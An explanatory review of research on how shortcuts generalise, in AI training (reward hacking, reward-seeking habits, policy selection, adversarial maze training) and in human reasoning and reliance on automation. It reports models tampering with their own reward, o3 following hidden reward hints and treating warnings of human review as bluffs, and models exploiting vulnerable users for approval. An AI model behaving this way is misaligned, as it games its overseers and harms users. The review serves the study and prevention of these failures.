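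The most serious reports come from Anthropic's own models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) summarises two of them. In a 2024 study, models trained on easily found exploits went on to more severe ones, such as tampering with their own reward, and standard safety training did not prevent this. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) found that models that learned to reward hack in the company's real training environments also misbehaved in safety tests and realistic agent tasks. Several measures helped, including a change to the training prompts called inoculation prompting. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that both studies used closed models and published few training details, so outsiders can't easily repeat them or find out which part of the training mattered.

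### Hints about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) studies the problem with a simple task in which the model chooses a number. The user's instructions point to one answer, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt suggests that an odd number will earn more reward. The researchers compared three versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3: one from early in the reinforcement learning that built its capabilities, one from late in that training, and the released model.

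The late version consistently followed the hint more often than the other two. This held when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade" instead of a reward, but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss", so the model wasn't simply obeying the most conspicuous text. It also decoded and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that a person would review its reasoning, a warning it sometimes dismissed as a bluff.

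Comparing early and late versions gives good evidence that training strengthened the preference. No coding trick could have carried over to such a simple choice. But the result doesn't show which training tasks were responsible, or whether any of them rewarded cheating. Tasks with perfectly accurate grading might also teach a model to pay close attention to grading.

It is also unclear why the model followed the hint. A strange prompt with a hidden hint resembles a puzzle, and a model might reasonably treat solving it as the real task. The released o3 followed the hint less often, probably because of safety training added before release. People discussing the experiment disagreed about how much that training had removed the tendency and how much it had taught the model to recognise a test.

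### Correct answers that teach the wrong habit

A shortcut can grow even when every answer in the training data is correct. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), demonstrated this with coding problems that included an incorrect test. A model could cheat by writing a special case that passed the incorrect test, when it should have written a general solution. The experiment had three steps:

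- They had GPT-4o-mini solve the problems with a prompt that encouraged cheating.
- They discarded every solution that cheated, which left 146 honest ones.
- They fine-tuned models on the honest solutions and the reasoning that led to them, but removed the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

In every model tested, this produced more cheating than training on honest solutions with the original prompt left in. GPT-4o cheated more than before training. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had cheated often before training, cheated less afterward.

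The likely cause is the reasoning in the training examples. It included a mention of a test in 50% of them, a stated intention to pass the tests in 32%, and a remark that a test was wrong in 20%. Fine-tuning makes everything in an example more likely, including the reasoning before a correct answer. The model learned to reason about the tests without being prompted to, and after training, nobody filtered out the cases where this led to cheating.

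This could increase cheating in one model and reduce it in another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model cheats only after thinking about the tests, so its rate of cheating is the chance that it thinks about them multiplied by the chance that it then cheats. Suppose also that training on honest answers halves the chance that it cheats once it has thought about the tests.

| | Thinks about tests | Cheats if it does | Overall rate |
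|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Model A, after | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Model B, before | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Model B, after | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |

A reader of the study suggested an explanation for the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In this explanation, Model A cheats more after training because it thinks about the tests five times as often as before. Model B already thought about them nearly every time, so the honest answers would have the larger effect on it.

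Some hidden cheating could have remained in the training set, but the team read many of the solutions and removed two or three that the automatic check had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no such check. The effect could also come from *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output through patterns that people can't see. This works best between closely related models, so finding the effect in several different models suggests that subliminal learning doesn't fully explain it. Training a model on the answers without the reasoning would be a more direct test. If the extra cheating disappeared, the reasoning would be the cause.

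The experiment shows transfer only to new problems similar to those in training, but it suggests how a shortcut could spread to other tasks. Writing a special case for a faulty test is useful only in coding, but on any task a model can think about how someone will check its answer. Reinforcement learning could spread that habit in the same way, since methods such as GRPO also strengthen everything the model wrote in a successful attempt. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming* (2025), a follow-up, found that the opposite change of prompt reduces misbehaviour.

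### When one general habit replaces many local ones

A general habit of thinking about reward has to compete with methods that work well on particular tasks. *Physics of RL* (2026) describes this competition with a simple mathematical model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. For each training environment, three quantities matter:

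- $p$ is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking.
- $s$, the reward-seeking skill, is the average reward of those attempts.
- $l$, the local skill, is the average reward of all other attempts.

The average reward is then

$$R = ps + (1-p)l.$$

The difference $s-l$ is called the skill gap. Write $z_p$, $z_s$ and $z_l$ for the log-odds of the three quantities, which keeps each of them between 0 and 1. If training in a single environment follows the gradient of $R$, they change at the rates

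$$\frac{dz_p}{dt}=k_p\,p(1-p)(s-l),\qquad \frac{dz_s}{dt}=k_s\,p\,s(1-s),\qquad \frac{dz_l}{dt}=k_l\,(1-p)\,l(1-l).$$

The constants $k$, called "learnabilities", set how fast each quantity can improve. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more than the alternative, and each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Suppose reward-seeking starts out rare but effective, with probability $p=0.01$ and skill $s=0.8$, compared with a local skill of $l=0.2$. If all the learnabilities are equal, the local skill gets nearly all the practice and catches up before reward-seeking can spread, so $p$ peaks at about 1.04% and then falls. Reward-seeking would reach half of all attempts only if its learnability, $k_p$, were roughly 28 times that of the local skill, $k_l$. Reward-seeking can also become dominant without an initial skill gap, if its own skill improves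 fast enough to overtake the local one.

Adding environments changes the result if reward-seeking transfers between them and local skills don't. Learning to search a shop's website doesn't help with a logic puzzle, but asking what the grader wants might help with both. If reward-seeking transfers completely, 28 environments increase it 28 times as fast as one would, while each local skill still improves only in its own environment. That would be enough for reward-seeking to take over in the example. If it started at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, it would need about 259 environments.

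*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in simulations, including some in which the environments vary in how similar they are to one another. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail over the local skills. This requires that reward-seeking initially earns more reward on average than the local skills and transfers at least as well.

The second condition is the most doubtful, because honest methods can transfer too. Arithmetic and careful reading of instructions are useful on many tasks. If such skills transferred better than thinking about the grader, then under the same equations a wider range of tasks could favour them instead. The equations also treat the two sets of skills as separate, although an AI that gets better at coding would presumably also get better at coding for reward. Correcting that assumption would make training more likely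 to favour reward-seeking.

Nobody has yet shown that the equations describe the training of a real language model. *Physics of RL* suggests testing them on small models in which researchers can set the skill gap. Even if the equations hold, a reward-seeking model need not behave badly, because on a new task it might do what a good grader would reward.

### When similar tasks give opposite results

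Eshuijs and colleagues found that similar tasks don't always affect models in similar ways, though they should if a general habit explained most reward hacking. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to advise simulated users. Half of the users gave higher ratings to replies that told them what they wanted to hear, even when this was bad for them. A model could also please these users harmlessly, for example by asking them questions, so the reward didn't require the harmful shortcut.

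Larger models learned to exploit these users less than smaller ones did when playing a therapist (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when acting as a general chatbot giving advice about similar problems (+0.81). Exploitation also rose with size in a third environment, about politics (+0.72).

Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the general-advice environment step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation. The results came close to those of the original therapist environment only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style that revealed it. Larger models seem better at acting on an explicit reason for caution, but also better at picking up subtle signs that a user wants approval.

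Each model was trained separately in each environment, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a shortcut learned in one carries over to another. But the results make general predictions about transfer less convincing, because the pattern of which models learned the shortcut reversed between two similar environments. The models' behaviour before training didn't help much to predict the outcome either. Three models from one family showed no sign of exploitation at the start but differed widely after training.

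### What training on one task does to ability on others

Training can also make a model worse at tasks it hasn't practised. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of four text environments and tested it on all four. The environments were WebShop (a simulated online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). The table shows success rates in percent for a model that had first learned from example attempts at three of the four.

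| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The model improved greatly at the task it was trained on and got worse at all the others. Similarity between tasks did little to prevent this. ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (laboratory work) involve similar actions, yet training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score more than training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle did.

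Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other abilities better when each step involves more information and the task needs longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, so they tested part of it by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions the model read in training. After WebShop training with these details, the model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without them, and its other two scores also rose. But in runs that started from a version of the model without the examples, the added details lowered Sokoban scores while raising most of the others.

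The initial examples also had mixed effects. They included WebShop, and the model trained on them lost only 4.3 points on WebShop after later training on Sokoban, compared with 19.4 points for the model trained without them. But the examples didn't include Sokoban, and the model trained on them lost 5.1 points on Sokoban after training on WebShop, while the other model gained 0.3. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its abilities on other tasks.

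A lower score on another task doesn't show that a shortcut has transferred, because the model may instead have lost some of the skill that task requires.

### The same reward, different behaviour elsewhere

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a case that lost skill can't explain. They put the label A or B in front of each multiple-choice science question, then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

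Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers on questions labelled A. After this training, the model almost always played Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. Because the questions were identical under both labels, training had changed which character the model played rather than making it forget any science.

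Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture of policies,

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, and the weight $w_i$ is the probability of using policy $\pi_i$. Let $r_i$ be the average training reward of policy $i$, and $\bar r$ the average for the whole mixture. If training changes only the weights, by following the gradient of the reward, the ratio between two of them changes according to

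$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}=w_i(r_i-\bar r)-w_j(r_j-\bar r).$$

They proved that any policy with less than the best training reward eventually disappears, however well it would have done elsewhere. If two policies share the best reward $r^*$, the right-hand side becomes $(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r)$. This is positive if $w_i > w_j$, so policy $i$'s lead grows even though both policies earn the same reward.

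Training that agrees with a shortcut could strengthen it, because the more common rule gets more practice and so gains faster. Suppose a model follows the shortcut in 10% of attempts and the correct strategy in 5%, and fails in the rest. It then trains only on congruent cases, where both rules always earn full reward. By the time failures are down to 1%, the model follows the shortcut about 95% of the time and the correct strategy about 4%. The odds favoring the shortcut have risen from 2:1 to more than 20:1, whereas the simple Bayesian learner would have kept them at 2:1.

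Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* uses similar equations to explore the consequences. In one simulation, a model can do a task from good or bad motives, which lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in a new situation afterwards. Runs with different starting mixtures of motives looked identical throughout training, but only those that started with more of the good motive behaved well in the new situation. When each update used only a few sampled attempts, as in real training, chance could also decide which of two evenly matched policies took over.

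Starting with a model that rarely cheats offers less protection when cheating gets more reward than honest work. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and cheating always works. If cheating starts out rare, training strengthens honest work first, because the model tries it more often. Once honest work is common, the average reward approaches 0.8, which is what honest attempts get. Cheating still gets more than the average, so with enough further training it takes over.

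Barzdukas and colleagues also built larger mixtures. In one, questions had six possible labels, and each of 20 policies answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. Training on three labels raised accuracy on them to about 60% and reduced it to zero on the others. In another, the labels were years, and each policy refused questions from after its own cut-off year. Training on 2025 questions raised accuracy for that year, and then training on 2026 questions did the same for 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because the mixture contained no policy that answered them, so training could not select one.

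The basic result also appeared in larger models, with different sets of questions, and with characters the model identified by the language of their reasoning instead of by name. But the researchers deliberately put the conflicting policies into the model, and found it hard to make the set-up more natural in several ways at once. The experiments show that training can select behaviour in this way, but they don't show that ordinary models contain such neatly separated policies.

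### How strong is the evidence for a general habit?

Transfer to new items of the same task is well established in both games and coding. Controlled studies also provide good evidence that a cue can transfer to a new task, though mostly from small models and few training runs. The evidence for a general habit of pleasing graders is weaker. The increase was small when Khursheed and colleagues moved from coding to clearly different tasks, and the largest increase with published figures came from scenarios that all had the same format. Company reports describe more realistic training but are hard for others to check. The strongest demonstrations of how training can select one behaviour over another use policies that researchers built in by hand.

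Many of these experiments also compare a model only with itself before training, so some of the change could come from reinforcement learning in general. A clearer test would train one copy of a model with a faulty checker and another with a sound one, as Helff and colleagues did, and then give both unrelated tasks whose prompts don't mention scores or rewards.

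## Can people be trained out of a shortcut?

Practising on cases that contradict a shortcut doesn't always stop people from using it. Lists with many conflicting colour words do reduce interference from reading, but some players of the spider game still planned badly after 35 rounds in which bad planning lost them points. People can learn from a conflicting case that a rule has failed without learning a better one. Some researchers have therefore added an explanation, while others have arranged the practice so that people can see for themselves why the rule fails.

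### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

A park has 140 people in it, with 100 more adults than children. How many children are there? The answer that usually comes to mind is 40, which is 140 minus 100. But 40 children would mean 140 adults, making 180 people. If there are $x$ children, there are $x+100$ adults, so $2x+100=140$ and $x=20$.

This is a version of the bat-and-ball problem. The shortcut is to subtract, and deleting a few words from the problem makes that give the right answer. If the park simply has 100 adults, there are 40 children. Psychologists can therefore compare conflict and congruent versions that are almost identical.

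In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave 147 French speakers problems like this one and problems of two other types. In a base-rate problem, a study includes 996 writers and 4 construction workers, and one person picked at random from it is strong. The person sounds like a construction worker but is much more likely to be a writer. Swapping the two numbers makes the problem congruent. In the third type, participants judged, for example, whether someone who had studied astronomy was more likely to be a longshoreman or both a longshoreman and a stargazer. The longer description fits better, but it can't be more likely, because everyone it covers is also a longshoreman.

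For each type, participants solved four conflict and four congruent problems, then three more conflict problems, then another four of each. After each of the three middle problems, 70 randomly chosen participants read a short explanation of the right answer and why the usual wrong answer fails. The explanations included no algebra and no feedback on the reader's performance. The other 77 solved the same problems without explanations.

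In the blocks before and after, everyone answered each problem twice. They had between three and eight seconds for the fast answer, depending on the type of problem, and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time, which left little room for working anything out. Then they answered again with no time limit. These are the scores on conflict problems:

| | Fast, before | Fast, after | Slow, before | Slow, after |
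|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 37.8% | 82.8% | 51.5% | 84.2% |
| Without explanations | 32.8% | 39.2% | 42.8% | 44.2% |

Three explanations per problem type more than doubled the accuracy of people's fast answers. Before training, extra time helped people correct some of their first answers, but afterwards it added almost nothing because their first answers were usually already right. About two-thirds of the participants had seen the original bat-and-ball problem before, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

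### Understanding or suspicion?

Accuracy on congruent problems, where the first thought is correct, stayed at about 90%. Trained people averaged 90.5% on fast answers and 92.8% on slow ones, and the others averaged 89.1% and 90.5%. This suggests that the trained group didn't simply learn to distrust whatever comes to mind first, which would have helped on conflict problems but hurt on congruent ones.

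Those averages combine the problems before and after training, so they could obscure a small decline but not a large one. Even if the trained group had answered every problem correctly before training, its fast accuracy afterwards must have been about 81% to give an average of 90.5%, whereas people who rejected every first thought would have scored close to zero.

Even with steady accuracy, some people may have exchanged one shortcut for another that happens to work on these problems. The congruent park problems don't contain the words "more than", so someone who had learned to subtract and then halve the result whenever those words appear would get both versions right. Similarly, choosing the larger group works on every base-rate problem in the experiment, because one group always outnumbers the other by about 200 to 1 or more. That rule would fail with 60 writers and 40 construction workers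 if the description fitted construction workers four times as often as writers, because the odds would then be 160 to 60 in favour of a construction worker.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement depended on explanation. The untrained group saw as many conflict problems and hardly improved, but nobody told them the answers, so the problems gave them little evidence against their shortcut. In a better comparison, cited by Franiatte and colleagues, Janssen, Raoelison and De Neys (2020) told people whether their answers to bat-and-ball problems were right. On average, this feedback made no significant difference.

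A person who learns that 40 is wrong still has to work out that the answer is 20. In a base-rate problem with two options, learning that one is wrong shows which is right, but not why. Feedback alone might therefore work better on these problems, as it did for many of the people who learned to choose between take-the-best and weighing.

### Coaching the planning instead of the outcome

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway and colleagues instead built a computer tutor for the version of the spider game in which the stakes grow, so the first reward on a route barely predicts the total. People without the tutor also practised on this version. The experiment therefore tests what coaching adds when the practice already contradicts the shortcut.

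The tutor gives feedback on a player's planning one step at a time. Let $b$ be what a player has seen so far, and $c$ the next step, which is either to reveal another stop or to start moving. The tutor calculates the value of each possible step as

$$Q(b,c)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(b,c,b')+\max_{c'}Q(b',c')\right],$$

where $b'$ is what the player knows afterwards. The immediate reward $r$ is minus one dollar for revealing a stop, or the expected earnings of the best available route for starting to move. The program finds these values by working backwards from situations in which there is nothing left to reveal. The loss from a poor step is then

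$$\text{loss}(b,c)=\max_{c'}Q(b,c')-Q(b,c).$$

After a mistake, the player had to wait for two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. Moving without looking at any stops led to a 42-second wait, so a mistake with half the loss led to a 22-second wait. The tutor also highlighted the stops that the player should have revealed. This method adapts reward shaping by applying the extra reward or penalty to planning steps instead of moves in the game.

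The best strategy is to look at the final destinations and, if one holds the top prize of 48, go there without checking the stops on the way. In the first experiment, 151 people played ten practice rounds and then twenty test rounds without help. Random routes would earn a score of 0 and the best strategy would earn 100.

| Feedback during practice | Test score | Rounds started by checking a final destination |
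|---|---|---|
| On each step of planning | 94.4 | 97.7% |
| On the first move | 73.5 | 64.5% |
| None | 77.0 | 66.1% |

With practice alone, people came to plan the right way in about two-thirds of rounds, so many of them learned something from the conflict cases. Feedback on their moves added nothing. A player who reads "You should have moved left" learns about that round's rewards, but the game draws new rewards for the next round.

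A later experiment with 417 people tested the delays and the highlighted stops separately. People averaged 87.5 with the full tutor and 75.8 with no feedback. Delays alone gave 77.7 and highlighting alone gave 71.8, neither clearly different from no feedback. Callaway and colleagues think that the delays matter most, but these results are evidence only that people needed both. Showing people the right step was not enough here, whereas explanations worked well in the reasoning experiment. The tutor highlighted what to look at without giving a reason, which may be why the highlighting had to be combined with a penalty.

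### Watching a rule fail

People can also work out the reason themselves if the practice makes it visible. Kumar and Dutt (2018), in *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, studied a common mistake about carbon dioxide. Many people assume that the amount in the atmosphere rises and falls along with emissions, which psychologists call the correlation heuristic. In fact, the amount changes by the difference between what goes in and what comes out:

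$$C_{t+1}=C_t+E_t-A_t,$$

where $C$ is the amount in the atmosphere, $E$ is emissions and $A$ is absorption by plants and oceans. Suppose emissions are 10 units a year and absorption is 5. The amount grows by 5 units a year. Cutting emissions to 7 only slows the growth to 2, so emissions fall while the amount in the atmosphere continues to rise. The shortcut predicts the right direction when emissions and the amount are both rising, and the wrong one after a cut like this.

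Students at an Indian technical university played two rounds of a computer simulation. They set emissions and absorption every five simulated years, trying to keep the amount on a target path for a century. A comparison group played Tetris for about as long. Both groups then sketched on paper the emissions and absorption that would produce a given path.

Half of the students saw problems with the same path but different stories, about glucose in the blood or the temperature of a room. The other half saw only climate problems, with different paths. Each figure below is the percentage of students in a group of 25 whose sketched emissions closely followed the amount in the atmosphere, or its equivalent in the temperature story.

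| Problem on paper | After Tetris | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Practised story (temperature) | 96% | 24% |
| New story (climate) | 92% | 44% |
| Practised path (rising) | 56% | 28% |
| New path (falling) | 76% | 32% |

This way of counting is imperfect, because a correct sketch can show emissions rising along with the amount, as long as absorption catches up by the end. But students also became much less likely to sketch flows that couldn't produce the path. On the new climate story, for instance, that error fell from 88% to 24%.

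Nobody explained the mistake to these students, but they could watch the amount keep rising after a cut and try something else, unlike people who learn only that 40 is the wrong number of children. The effect may depend on enough practice of the right kind, because a single round on a harder path in a second experiment did not clearly reduce use of the correlation heuristic.

### Experiencing a failure or only hearing about it

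Someone using an automated aid can likewise take the shortcut of accepting its advice or follow the correct strategy of checking it. Both lead to the same action when the aid is right. A very reliable aid therefore produces few cases where the two conflict, and users may not notice those cases.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis, which participants could check against readings of tanks and gas flows. Some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses in training. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants later followed a wrong diagnosis. They had generally checked the aid's diagnoses less, a habit that was stronger in participants who had never seen it fail.

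A related experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used missed alarms instead. All 23 participants, engineering students, heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. For the rest, it caught all ten. In the main session, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults, then missed the tenth. Among those who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the miss, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms.

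When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. A single real failure had nearly the same effect on the warned group as the training had on the others. But participants had learned only to watch for missed alarms, not to doubt the aid in general. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

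Wrong diagnoses from an automated aid teach people to check it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), warned all 88 participants that the aid was imperfect, then gave half of them one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 who had seen the early failure followed this final diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't (20.4%).

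This experiment also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final, wrong one. If agreeing cases strengthen a shortcut, people who had seen twenty correct diagnoses should have been more likely to follow the wrong one than people who had seen five. Among those with no early failure, three of 22 followed it after twenty correct diagnoses and six of 22 after five. These groups are too small to show that a longer run of correct diagnoses makes people less likely to follow a wrong one, but there is no sign that it makes them more likely to. Trust in the aid did rise at first with repeated success, so people's opinions of the aid may not match how they use it.

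A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from favouring automated advice. These results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five of the eleven people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so more checking would not have helped them.

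### When AI advice is sometimes wrong

Similar questions arise with AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Everyone saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell whether these made them more trusting.

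In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how often an AI tool failed at first. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

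Bids equal to the prize multiplied by the tool's success rate would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people responded to errors much less than the tool's record warranted. They also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and may have doubted their ability. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. However, bids measure willingness to use a tool, and someone who bids less may be no better at spotting its mistakes.

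Distrust can also be too broad. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%. People who did better on the items with misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 items where the AI was right. Some of them apparently resisted bad advice by ignoring advice in general, a kind of suspicion that the congruent problems ruled out in the French experiment. The pattern was weaker in a dermatology task for professionals. In another of the paper's experiments, the AI's quality dropped partway through, and performance fell sharply before partly recovering.

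A warning may help when people can easily see the error for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students were asked to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI gave wrong advice on every sample with 40% dark cells and correct advice on all the others. The students later worked without the AI.

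| What students read about the AI | Errors on these samples with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The groups differed most clearly in the second half of the assisted part. Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy followed it more than before, while those who had read about its errors stayed cautious. The differences after the AI was removed were not statistically reliable. All three groups performed similarly on the other samples, so the warning didn't stop people using good advice. In a later experiment, though, people with an AI and a general warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

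### How far the training carries

Most of these experiments tested people soon after training, on tasks much like the ones they had practised.

| Training | Similar new tasks | Less similar tasks | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained reasoning problems | Large gain | Not tested | Two months, in earlier studies |
| Planning tutor | 17 points above practice alone | 8 points above practice alone | One day |
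| Climate simulation | Large gain | Not tested | Same session |
| Failures of an aid | Fewer errors with the same kind of failure | No gain with another kind of failure | Same session |

The French experiment had no follow-up, but Franiatte and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people were still more accurate two months after training than before it. Repeating the training within a week made the effect stronger and longer-lasting.

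The most informative tests of transfer used the planning tutor. In one, people who had practised on the spider game planned flights with five steps instead of three. Those who had used the tutor scored 74.6, while those who had only practised scored 57.5. In a separate experiment with a day's delay, the scores were 81.2 and 57.6.

The least similar task was planning a cheap road trip by looking up hotel prices. The trip had to end in a city with an airport, where prices varied most, so it again made sense to start from the destination. People who had used the tutor scored 52.2, compared with 43.9 after practice alone and 48.8 after feedback on moves, though the difference from the feedback group was not clear. By the end of practice, tutor users were starting nearly every game from the destination, but they did so in only 46.3% of road trips, even though they had just been asked how the game's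 lesson could help someone plan one.

In a further experiment, Callaway and colleagues found that people who carried the strategy over to a new task sometimes used it where it had no particular advantage. They hadn't learned to recognise when the strategy works, so training meant to remove one shortcut could create another. Callaway and colleagues want to solve that problem before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

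## How can an AI system's training be arranged to prevent reliance on a shortcut?

While a teacher can explain to people why a rule fails, designers of AI systems more often change the training itself. They can search for cases that contradict the shortcut, reorder the cases, or change the extra rewards that guide learning. They can also keep training in which every case agrees with the shortcut and change what the system learns from it, which partly works.

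### Searching for mazes where the mouse fails

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem says that a corner-seeking mouse can pass its training if conflict mazes are rare enough. Their remedy is to measure the mouse's failures differently. The *expected regret* of a policy π in a maze θ is the gap between the best return that any policy could average there and the return that π averages:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

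In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 mazes are conflict cases. If the best possible return is 0.9 in every maze, a mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 0 in the congruent mazes and 0.9 in the conflict mazes. Its average regret is only 0.018, so ordinary training may not change its behavior. But its largest regret is 0.9, so a program that looked for high-regret mazes would soon give the mouse only conflict cases.

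This turns training into a contest. One program, the adversary, picks whatever mix of mazes Λ gives the mouse the most regret, and the mouse learns to make that worst case as mild as possible:

$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This objective is called *minimax expected regret*. An adversary that looked for low returns would be less useful, because it could choose mazes with the cheese walled off. Every policy scores 0 in those mazes, so the mouse would learn nothing. Regret there is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing them.

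Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return on the true goal after training is within ε of the best possible on any mix of mazes. Because the policy can see which maze it is in, some policy plays perfectly in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mix. The conflict share α doesn't appear in the theorem because the adversary can ignore how rare conflict cases are in the original mix. The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary and weakens in proportion to how far the real one falls short.

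Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mix, with two kinds of adversary. The simpler one stores high-regret mazes and makes the mouse replay them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored mazes and keeps the edited versions that are hard. Both need an estimate of regret. The realistic estimate compares the mouse's current return in a maze with the highest return it has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also used a program to calculate the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only in small games.

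When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the adversarial methods worked with 1% conflict mazes, and some worked with fewer, while random training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret generalised well in all three games at every share above zero, down to one maze in 100,000. In nearly every set-up, conflict mazes were more common among those the adversary presented than in the original mix, as the theory predicts.

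The exception was the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL with the realistic estimate did worse than random training. Congruent mazes had three keys and ten chests, and conflict mazes had ten keys and three chests. Suppose the best possible return in a conflict maze is 0.6, and a mouse that wastes time on keys gets 0.4, so the true regret is 0.2. If no attempt has beaten 0.4 in that maze, the estimate is 0 and the adversary discards the maze. High returns rarely happen by luck with so few chests, so the estimate is most misleading in the mazes where the mouse's habit reduces its reward.

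The adversaries also could not prevent the shortcut when α was 0, because the starting mix contained no conflict mazes for them to select. Replay can only repeat mazes that have already appeared, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits never turned a congruent maze into a conflict one. When a further test allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented the shortcut even when α was 0.

So the method rests on someone being able to generate conflict cases. The designer needn't know that the mouse favours corners, but must have built a simulator in which the cheese can move. If every maze available before deployment has the cheese in the corner, the adversary will find no regret. (Where conflict cases are easy to make, a search may be unnecessary, since moving just 2% of the coins greatly reduced the shortcut in CoinRun.)

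The other assumption is that the reward is correct in the conflict cases. In the train puzzles with the faulty checker, a model that just listed the trains' directions got full marks, so its regret was 0 on every puzzle and an adversary could not have exposed the shortcut. Minimax training would do more harm in the Absent Supervisor game. An agent that avoided the forbidden tile when nobody was watching would have positive regret on the reward it observed, so the training would push it onto the tile.

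### Choosing the order of the cases

If a designer already has conflict cases, the point in training at which the learner meets them may matter. Villani, Daniels and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics* using Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from piles. Nim suits this study because mathematicians know the perfect strategy and can list the coarser rules a learner might learn instead.

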